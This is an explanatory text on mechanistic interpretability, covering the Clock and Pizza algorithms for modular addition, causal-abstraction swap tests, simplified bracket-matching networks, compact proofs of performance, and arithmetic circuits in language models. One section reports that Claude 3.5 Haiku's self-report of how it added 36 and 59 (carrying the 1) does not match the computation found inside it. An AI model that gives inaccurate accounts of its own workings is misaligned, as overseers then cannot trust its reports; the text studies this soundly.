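### A second way to get the same answers

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some added correctly by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they call the method described above the Clock and the new one the Pizza.

The Pizza also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but it then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average is the midpoint of the straight line between them. For 9 and 5 on an ordinary clock, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint for 8 and 6 lies in the same direction but further out, and the one for 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the straight line through 1 and 7. Each answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can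 find the answer by finding which line is closest to the midpoint. The areas around these lines are shaped like slices of pizza.

The score is now

score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The second part is the Clock's score. The first part is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. For 9 and 5, it is cos(30° × 4/2) = cos 60° = 0.5, so every score is half what it was.

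| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −0.5 |

Both methods choose 2. They differ more when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, so the factor is zero and every candidate scores 0. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is also the centre, although the answer is 4 instead of 2. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are, and a single Pizza easily gets these wrong.

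The networks make up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of all sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

Which method a network learns depends partly on how it is built. The Clock has to multiply numbers that depend on the inputs. A transformer can do this with attention, which uses the inputs to calculate how much weight to give each one. The Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, and two ordinary units can produce an absolute value, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The Pizza network in the main comparison used fixed attention that weighted the inputs equally. When the researchers increased the amount of attention across a series of networks, the learned method switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock.

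Both kinds of network give the same answers, so the researchers had to compare their scores. In the Pizza network, the score of the right answer depended on how far apart the two numbers were, as the extra factor implies. For each circle separately, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula explained about 75%, which might have seemed good enough to someone who hadn't considered the Pizza formula.

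Many of the networks used neither method in its pure form. Some seemed to be hybrids, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves instead of circles. Zhong and colleagues left those lines and curves for later study. By their criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks used circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers. Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results across networks of different depths, so the proportions may depend on details of training. Still, a summary of how one small network adds is poor evidence about how another does it.

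### Testing a summary by swapping values

To test more generally whether a summary describes the steps a network actually takes, researchers check whether changing a step in the summary has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. If it does, they call the summary a *causal abstraction* of the network.

If the shop till adds column by column, it carries a 1 from the second column to the third when it adds 2.75 and 1.50, and a 0 when it adds 2.25 and 1.50. Replacing the 1 with the 0 during the first sum should then make the till show 3.25 instead of 4.25. If the till counts up a penny at a time, it has no carried 1 to replace.

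*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* describes the same operation for a network. The network runs on one input, but some of its internal values are set to what they would be for another input. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The summary's swap accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the output changes as the summary predicts.

The parts of a trained network aren't labeled, so researchers also need a *mapping* that specifies which activations correspond to each step in the summary. A value in the summary may be spread across many units, and a single unit may contribute to several values. Much of the recent dispute about causal abstraction concerns how much freedom researchers should have in choosing the mapping.

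### When several summaries pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such methods lead to a single summary. It used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two layers of three units between the inputs and the output. The network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

First they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and found 85. For each part, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its units as logical steps such as AND and OR, which makes more than 45,000 in all. Next they started with two candidate algorithms instead and looked for mappings with a swap accuracy of 100%. They found 159, including some for each algorithm.

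Two interpretations can fit the same unit perfectly. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes OR if we count any activation above 0 as "yes", and AND if we count only 2 as "yes".

The problem was worse in larger networks. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

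But XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, which lets many descriptions fit it. The number of interpretations fell when they trained a network on several logical tasks at once, at least up to four. Modular addition has thousands of inputs and many possible answers, which should rule out far more descriptions. Méloux and colleagues didn't test modular addition, so we don't know how many would remain.

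They also discuss whether it matters that a network can have several summaries. People who want a summary only to predict and control a network may be happy with any that lets them do so. Wu and colleagues made this argument in an earlier dispute, after critics said that a swap can activate normally dormant pathways and so give a misleading picture of how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still helped people predict and manipulate the network.

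That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to adjust the network they tested, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to predict what the network will do in a new situation, where two summaries that agree on every test so far may disagree. Choosing the simplest summary doesn't always solve this, since simplicity failed to single one out in the XOR experiments.

### When the mapping does the work

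In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers can use a mapping of any complexity, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task passes the swap test on every network that does the task.

To see why, suppose a clerk is hidden inside the till. He works out the prices in the customer's basket from the wheels, does the sum by whatever method we want to test, and sets the wheels to show his result. Every swap will come out as predicted, but only because of the clerk. For this to work, the wheels must contain enough information to recover the prices, and every total must have some position of the wheels that displays it. These requirements correspond to two of the assumptions in the proof, and Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting both.

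They also showed that a computer can find such mappings in practice. One task used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The language model has to supply the name "Juana". They tested the summary that the model checks the order in which the names appear. With a complicated mapping, this summary reached a swap accuracy of 100% even on untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

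Philosophers have long known a version of this problem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects it with "triviality" arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle against simple accounts of when a physical system carries out a computation. If we may match a system's states to a computation's steps however we like, almost anything will count as computing almost anything. Many philosophers expected to solve this with stricter conditions on the matching, such as requiring that changes to the system have the right effects. Sutter and colleagues' result suggests that this requirement isn't enough by itself.

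Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to allow only simple mappings. Researchers often use linear ones, which can rotate the space of activations but can't do complicated calculations of their own. As one language model learned the task with the names, the swap accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most complicated mappings had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. Linear mappings therefore seem to reflect better what the model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally, and some networks may store information in ways that linear mappings miss.

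The other remedy is to test the mapping on new material. When the researchers fitted the complicated mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, so its perfect score was little evidence about the model. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a summary is right, but it makes it less likely that the match comes entirely from the mapping.

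The summary of the addition network is less vulnerable to this objection. Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines, which are fixed functions, directly in the weights and activations, rather than training a powerful program to match the network to their algorithm. The Pizza algorithm is a more relevant challenge, because a network can learn it instead, and the researchers needed detailed predictions about the scores to detect it.

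### Finding the explanation or choosing one

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network contains a single explanation of its own behaviour, so they would say the researchers found one that was already there. They would reject the Clock as an explanation of a Pizza network, even though both methods give the same sums.

Research on multiplication offers some support for this view. Earlier researchers who studied networks that multiply modulo a prime number found what looked like a messy mixture of all possible waves. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, they saw this mixture because they had used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication revealed a simple pattern in a network that multiplied modulo 113, because the network was converting multiplication into addition.

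We can do the same with multiplication modulo 13. Every number from 1 to 12 is the remainder when some power of 2 is divided by 13. For example, 2⁹ leaves 5 and 2⁵ leaves 6. To multiply 5 by 6, we add the exponents 9 and 5. The remainders repeat every 12 powers, so we add the exponents as hours on a clock and get 2. The product is therefore 2², or 4, which matches the remainder when 5 × 6 = 30 is divided by 13. A network can therefore look impossible to summarise until somebody thinks of the right way to describe it.

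The XOR results are harder for Ayonrinde and Jaburi to accommodate, because those rival summaries also matched the network's internal values. They could point out that the unit in the earlier example has an activation of 0, 1 or 2, so calling it AND or OR loses information, and "it counts how many inputs are on" fits better. But if the best explanation is always the one closest to the activations, it may end up describing the whole calculation and no longer be a summary.

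Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one natural division into parts. They defend *explanatory pluralism*, the view that understanding something often takes several models suited to different purposes, and they judge a description of a network by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does. On this view, "it adds modulo 59", "it finds which slice the midpoint is in" and "its units compute absolute values" can all be good explanations of a Pizza network. The first would suit someone choosing a network for a task, and the last would suit someone repairing the network.

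This seems right about descriptions at different levels of detail. But it doesn't make the Clock and the Pizza equally good descriptions of the same circle in the same network, because they make different predictions. If a network with a single circle has trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite, only the Pizza explains why. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for errors of this kind to work out which algorithm a system uses. So we can accept that there are many correct summaries and still reject one that gets the steps wrong.

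### What a reader learns, and whether trust was at stake

Anyone who can read a clock can understand the basic idea of the addition network in a minute. But knowing that idea helps less than one might expect in predicting what the network does or answering "what if" questions about it.

A reader hardly needs the summary to predict the network's answers, because knowing only that it adds modulo 113 is enough to predict almost all of them. The algorithm is more useful for "what if" questions, such as what would happen if someone deleted one of the circles. But the picture of a single clock isn't enough to answer those, because it doesn't show why the network needs five circles, or why a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. The full summary explains both, but it requires some trigonometry.

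The shortest version is easy to grasp but leaves out something important, and including it makes the explanation harder to follow. This is a mild form of the problem described in the argument from omission, and it arises even though the network's task is simple and the full algorithm fits on a page.

Trust doesn't seem to be at issue in this case. Nobody needs a neural network to do modular addition when a cheap calculator can do it, and nobody has entrusted this network with anything. The argument from reasons also barely applies. We want to know why a judge was lenient because her reasons may be bad, but we have no comparable worry about why the network answered 2.

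Someone who wanted to rely on the network could check all 12,769 sums, which a computer can do almost instantly, and list any errors. They would then know exactly when to rely on it, without knowing how its algorithm uses circles. No unfamiliar inputs would remain, because the network cannot receive a number above 112.

A summary would be far more valuable for a system that nobody can check completely, such as a large language model, which can receive a practically unlimited number of questions. But the summary would also be harder to verify. Even a small network that checks whether brackets match can receive sequences that nobody has tested, and a summary that fits every tested sequence may be wrong about others.

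## Matching brackets: a summary that held on familiar inputs and failed on new ones

In a balanced string of brackets, such as { ( [ ] ) }, every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type, and the pairs never cross. A network can learn to complete such strings, but nobody can test it on all of them, whereas the addition network had only 12,769 possible sums. There are 16,796 ways to arrange ten pairs of brackets and more than six billion for twenty pairs, even before choosing the types.

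Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* to test whether a simplified version of a network still behaves like the network when the inputs change. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket and a depth of up to 10, where the *depth* at any point is the number of brackets still open. They scored the networks only on the harder closing brackets, those at least 10 places after their opening brackets.

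### The algorithm the networks seemed to learn

Suppose a string begins like this:

| Bracket | { | ( | [ | ] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two brackets are still open, and the next closing bracket has to match the one that opened last. To find that one, we look back for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, 2. That bracket is round, so the next closing bracket must be round too.

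Other researchers had already worked out by hand how a two-layer transformer could follow this rule. The first layer counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, and averages these values. Here the average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and since this is the fourth bracket, the depth is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The second layer then uses attention to find the most recent opening bracket at that depth.

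In these networks, each position in the string has two lists of 32 numbers, called a query and a key. To decide how much attention the current position gives an earlier one, the network multiplies the current position's query by the earlier position's key, number by number, and adds up the products. The higher the total, the more attention the earlier position gets.

Friedman and colleagues' simplified pictures of what the networks had learned looked much like the handwritten algorithm. In the first layer, opening and closing brackets had opposite values. In the second, the keys and queries varied mainly with depth and position. The first layer also stored information that the rule doesn't need, such as each bracket's type. Even so, a researcher could reasonably have stopped there and published the summary "the network calculates the depth, then finds the last unmatched bracket".

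### Three simplified networks

Friedman and colleagues then tested how much the simplified pictures left out. They simplified the second layer's attention in three ways, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and ran each simplified network and the original on the same strings.

One method was to keep only a few dimensions. A list of 32 numbers is a point in a 32-dimensional space, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a sample of points. If we applied a similar technique to the latitude, longitude and altitude of every house in the Netherlands, we could drop altitude and lose very little, but using the same two directions for houses in Switzerland would leave out large differences in altitude. The researchers chose their directions from 1,000 training strings.

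They also tried sorting the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replacing each key or query with the average of the nearest group. This lets readers describe the attention case by case, as in "queries in this group go with keys in that one".

Finally, they gave all the attention to the bracket with the highest total, instead of spreading it over several. This step doesn't require a sample of strings.

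### New patterns and greater depths

Some test strings had a pattern of opening and closing brackets from training, but with different types of bracket. Others had new patterns, and still others were nested more deeply than any string in training, with depths of up to 20.

| Test strings | Original network | Keeping four dimensions | Attending to one bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns | Always right | Almost always agrees with the original | Close match |
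| New patterns | Almost always right | Often disagrees | Close match |
| Greater depths | Right about 75% of the time | Often disagrees | Slightly more accurate than the original |

On familiar patterns, four of the network's 32 dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all of its predictions. The other 28 mattered on new patterns, where the original network still did well but the simplified one didn't. Testing only familiar patterns would have missed this. Grouping the lists produced the same kind of gap. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did badly on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

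This seems to have happened partly because the directions with the most variation distinguished odd depths from even ones better than they captured exact depth. A simplified network could therefore confuse a bracket at depth 2 with one at depth 4. It was still precise enough for the familiar strings, which were also short. But the gap also appeared on new patterns of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

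Limiting attention to one bracket caused the opposite error. On deep strings, the original network sometimes gave the most attention to the right bracket but gave so much to others that its answer was wrong. Removing that extra attention made the network better at matching brackets and therefore a worse description of the original. The one-sentence summary has the same fault. Its rule works at any depth, so someone relying on it would expect the network to be right at depth 15 too, but the network is wrong about a quarter of the time on deep strings.

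When the researchers drew fresh strings from the same source as the training data, almost all of them had new patterns, so few counted as familiar. The results on these strings were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The simplified networks therefore went wrong on ordinary new strings as well as on unusually deep ones.

### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger, four-layer transformers to predict the next character in about 200,000 functions in the programming language Java. Each layer performs several attention calculations, called heads, and this time they simplified one head at a time. They counted only characters that the original network predicted correctly.

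The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java code. The difference was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, where the network has to find an exact place earlier in the code, than for spaces and keywords. For repeated names, one head mattered much more than the others. When the researchers kept 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, the simplified and original networks agreed 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on an unfamiliar language.

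However, more deeply nested Java code caused no clear gap. The researchers suggest that the surrounding text in human-written code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In another task, turning instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands, longer instructions caused a small gap and a new verb caused none.

### Summaries for situations nobody has tested

People want a summary mostly for inputs that nobody has tested. These experiments suggest that a summary may be least accurate on those inputs, and that good results on familiar ones don't reveal this. Those results also don't reveal whether the summary underestimates the network, which might put people off using it where it works well, or overestimates it, which could lead them to rely on it where it fails.

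This is direct evidence for the argument from omission, since the researchers measured how much the missing detail mattered. But they studied small networks and simplified one part at a time, using directions and groups taken from the training data. They think including more unusual strings in the sample might close some of the gaps. It might not close all of them, because a detail can be important for new inputs and still account for very little of the variation, and because people can only include unusual inputs they have thought of.

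People can use a summary to predict what a network will do with a new kind of input, and then check the prediction. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that we should judge theories of AI this way. They give the example of Charles Darwin, who saw an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar had a moth with an equally long tongue. Others found the moth four decades later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues complain that most studies of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, look at a single model, often at a single point in its training.

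### A unit that seemed to have three meanings

Summaries of single units can fail in the same way. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers often collect the sentences that activate it most and look for something they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021).

Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia reported events and began with a date, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear and simple meaning for the unit, which the other two would have contradicted.

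Unit 221 wasn't unusual. The researchers examined 25 units chosen at random and found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit across four collections of text. Patterns were just as common for random directions in the space of activations as for single units.

They attribute this partly to each collection occupying its own region of that space, where similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along in any direction therefore tend to resemble one another. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are in the mountains and the northernmost towns in the Netherlands are near the sea, although "north" doesn't mean mountains or sea. The researchers also acknowledge that people sometimes see patterns where there are none, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several collections of text. Some interpretations would hold up, because a few units did have a consistent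 relationship with particular words in all four collections.

### Tests on larger language models

The same problem appears in models with billions of weights. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits that could do a task almost as well as the whole model. In one task, the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. They scored each circuit on a scale where 0 means no better than having the circuit switched off and 1 means as good as the whole model, although scores can fall outside this range.

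In Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, a circuit found using questions about the first object on the list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The study compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across three models and four tasks. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. The results depended on the task, and when the task was to continue a repeated sequence, every circuit worked on the other variants.

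A high score can also hide that a circuit combines two mechanisms. The researchers mixed sums and box questions in equal numbers and looked for a single circuit in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. But a circuit found using sums alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the mixed circuit had apparently combined two different mechanisms. They recommend sorting the examples by which parts of the model contribute to each answer before looking for circuits.

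*Failure by Interference* (2025) also studies bracket matching, but in ordinary language models. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, a single attention head accounted for over 90% of the model's performance at closing one or two brackets, as long as the researchers kept all the layers that don't use attention. With three brackets, they needed 1,264 heads, apparently counting each head again at every position in the text. "This head closes the brackets" would therefore be an excellent summary of the model's behavior with one or two brackets, but a very poor one with three.

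Knowing that the circuit changes between inputs can be useful even when no short summary covers every case. Sun (2025) argues in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that a model that learns a different algorithm for every input length must fail beyond some length, because its capacity is limited. Someone who found such changes inside a model would have reason to be cautious before seeing it make a mistake.

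### Turning a summary into a proof

Testing more kinds of input can't rule out a failure on the next kind. For some small networks, however, researchers can use a summary to prove a minimum level of performance for the network over all its possible inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all seemed to do this by paying more attention to larger numbers and then copying the one that got the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplied the attention it got by about 3.4, so 40 got about 12 times as much attention as 38.

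A computer can try all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, and the networks are right on 99.92% of them on average. But the number of inputs grows so quickly with the length of the list that trying them all soon becomes impossible. The researchers therefore wrote programs that calculate a percentage from a network's weights, and proved that the network's true accuracy can't be lower than that percentage. Such a program can take shortcuts if it is designed around how the network works.

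One shortcut uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Take the input 12, 38, 40, 10. Simpler inputs such as 12, 12, 40, 10 and 38, 38, 40, 10 contain at most one number besides the largest and the last. They keep the last number because the network answers from its position. If the network correctly answers 40 for these simpler inputs, it must also be right for the original input, which mixes them, so the program only has to check the simpler ones.

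| Method | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Checking only the simpler inputs | 95% | about 34 million |
| Using the whole explanation | 70% at best | about 2 million |

The summary makes the proof millions of times shorter, but it also weakens the guarantee, because the summary is only approximately true. The networks contain small irregularities that it doesn't explain, and a proof has to allow for the most harm these could do.

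Suppose a shop till rounds every price to the nearest 5 cents. Each price can be wrong by up to 2 cents, so if that is all we know, we can only guarantee that the total for 100 items is within €2 of the right amount. In practice, most of the errors would cancel out and the total would typically be wrong by about 14 cents. But we can't prove this without knowing something about the prices. If every price in the shop ended in 98 cents, the total would be €2 too high.

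In a network, errors can grow even faster, because each step multiplies the results of earlier steps. The attention in these networks depends on several tables of weights multiplied together. Gross and colleagues found only a small error when they simplified the final product. But when they simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, researchers may have to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of proofs about the worst case.

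This makes the argument from omission more precise, since the strength of the guarantee depends on how much damage the omitted details could do. It also offers a way to compare rival summaries. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations of networks that work out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. Two earlier teams had published different explanations of how such networks do this, and neither led to a useful guarantee. Wu and colleagues used their own explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, three times faster than by trying every input.

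A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95% could still be wrong on more than 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and you can't tell which ones from the percentage alone. The method also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers, but which nobody has for giving good advice.

Researchers can also try to prove that a summary matches the network, whether or not the network's answers are right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) do this for image-recognition networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use a verification program to prove that a network and a circuit taken from it give similar outputs for every possible small change to a given picture. Circuits that had been checked only on sample pictures could stop matching the network after tiny changes. These proofs cover only small changes to known inputs, so a similar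 proof for bracket strings nested to depth 5 would not cover strings nested to depth 15.

Such guarantees are not yet possible for language models, even small ones. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tried to automate the proofs for a model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories. The researchers used a program to break the model's activations into separate features, and calculated how much error remained. They obtained meaningful guarantees for individual layers but not for the whole model. Much of the error arose because several features often affect the same unit at once, so describing each feature separately leaves out how they combine. The researchers reduced this overlap, but they say the method isn't yet practical for large models.

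## Adding 36 and 59: what a language model computes and what it says it did

Unlike a network that matches brackets, a language model can describe what it does. If asked how it did a sum, it will give a short, clear summary within seconds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares one such *self-report* with the calculation found inside the model.

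The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. Children learn this method at school, but the calculation inside the model looked different.

### Two paths to 95

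Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the approximate size of the sum of 36 and 59 separately from its last digit. On one path, some parts of the model respond to a number near 36 together with a number near 60, and these activate other parts that stand for a sum near 92. On the other path, some parts respond to one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9, whatever their size, and these activate parts that stand for a sum ending in 5. Of the numbers ending in 5, only 95 is close to 92.

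The last-digit path is a memorised table, much like the one most people know. The size path is less familiar and needs no carried 1 because it treats 36 and 59 as whole quantities instead of splitting them into tens and ones.

The model can still answer correctly if its estimate is a few units off. If the estimate were closer to 85 than to 95, the model would presumably answer 85, which is also what a child gets by forgetting to carry. So even from a wrong answer, we might not be able to tell which method the model had used.

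Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain why the model needs a table at all. Suppose we want a single unit that is active whenever two digits add up to 5. The unit receives a contribution from the first digit and another from the second, and is active if their total is above zero. Write p₁ for the contribution of a 1 in first place, q₄ for that of a 4 in second place, and so on. Then

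(p₁ + q₄) + (p₂ + q₃) = (p₁ + q₃) + (p₂ + q₄)

The totals on the left side, for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, must both be positive. At least one total on the right must then be positive too, so the unit will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't make 5. A network can't get from the digits to their sum in one step, so it needs intermediate parts that respond to particular combinations, such as 6 with 9.

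The part for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no sums, which nobody could have learned from the model's self-report about carrying. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this part's activity with that of the part for 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead.

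### Tracing the paths through a replacement model

Single units in a language model usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers couldn't find the two paths by inspecting units directly. They trained a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's layers, except those that use attention. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, this network had up to 30 million units, called *features*. On average, only about 235 were active for each piece of text, which made it easier to work out what each feature responded to. To study addition, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

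The result is a surrogate model, like LIME's straight line for Ines's credit score, but it has to imitate each of the network's layers as well as its final output. Ameisen and colleagues report an average error of about 22% in reproducing the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a smaller research model, the best replacement predicted the same next piece of text as the original in only half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest ones.

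To study a particular prompt, they therefore add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original model, and copy the original's attention. The replacement then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Next they draw a graph of which features influence which others, remove the least influential features, and group similar ones by hand. The two paths come from such a graph.

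A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the features for rough size disturbed the size path and left the last-digit path alone. These results support the claim that the paths are separate and that both affect the answer. But when the researchers reversed the features for the final 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although the same logic would predict 92 because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The two-path account is therefore too simple to predict every effect of changing the features.

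Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. The graphs also don't explain why the model's attention goes where it does, which can be the most important step. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

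Labelling the features is also difficult. Based on examples of ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled the feature for 6 and 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They discovered the mistake only because they could test every two-digit sum. They can't run a similar check on features for refusing a request, for example, because no complete list of requests exists.

The evidence that the self-report was wrong is incomplete. The researchers repeated their analysis on the conversation in which the model described carrying the 1, and found the same features active when it produced 95. That is good evidence that the two paths largely produced the answer, but weaker evidence that no other method contributed, since the uninterpreted corrections could contain one.

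### Many small rules or one rotation

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) summarise arithmetic in language models differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they studied four models and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make certain answers more likely, rather than a proper algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

In a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights, about 200 units in each of 16 layers were enough to do most of one kind of arithmetic, such as subtraction. Researchers could match 91% of these units to a simple rule. One unit, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180. The problem 226 − 68 meets the conditions of several rules. Each slightly raises the score the model gives to the answer 158, but none is enough to produce that answer alone.

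To test this, they switched off all the units for one kind of rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It fell less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because the remaining rules still favoured the right answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a much tidier account. They studied three models, two of which (GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B) Nikankin and colleagues had also examined, and concluded that all three add by a version of the Clock, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. A model represents each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these make a kind of spiral, or helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions:

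| Circle repeats after | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Combined position | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 turn | 1/2 turn | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 turn | 4/5 turn | 0, after a full turn | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 turn | 9/10 turn | 5/10 turn, after a full turn | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 turn | 59/100 turn | 95/100 turn | It is about 95 |

The word "about" is needed because neighbouring numbers on the largest circle are only 3.6° apart, so a slightly inexact reading gives an approximate size. Neighbours on the last-digit circle are 36° apart, which makes them much harder to confuse.

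To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J an addition problem, replaced its activations for the first number with values calculated from the helix for a different number, and measured how much the score of the corresponding new answer rose. It rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they used the different number's real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial curve with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, and they accept that the models may also represent numbers in ways it doesn't capture.

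These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because Nikankin and colleagues looked at what single units respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at the shape that many units' activations form together. A unit that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule and also responds to one position on the circle for last digits. Ameisen and colleagues likewise regard the circles as essentially more and less precise versions of the paths they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar division, in which some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer while others mainly determine properties such as whether it is odd or even. However, the circles don't account for Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

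There is still disagreement about whether the models follow an algorithm. A perfect rotation would never give a wrong answer, but GPT-J got only 80.5% of two-digit sums right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and a newer Llama model got 98%. The rotation therefore idealizes what these models do. The summary of the bracket networks has the same fault, because its rule worked at depths where the networks failed.

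The bag of heuristics at least leads us to expect errors, but it doesn't help much in predicting them. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had suspected that it fails when too few apply. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave slightly less support to the correct answer. A user who knew both summaries would understand a good deal about GPT-J but still wouldn't know which fifth of its sums to check.

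The circles have passed one test on unfamiliar material. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used ordinary addition to locate them in a Llama model, then tried them on questions about things that repeat in a cycle, such as months. Changing the model's position on the circles changed its answers to these questions too. The model reused the circles that suit ordinary decimal numbers, even for months, where one might have expected a circle of 12.

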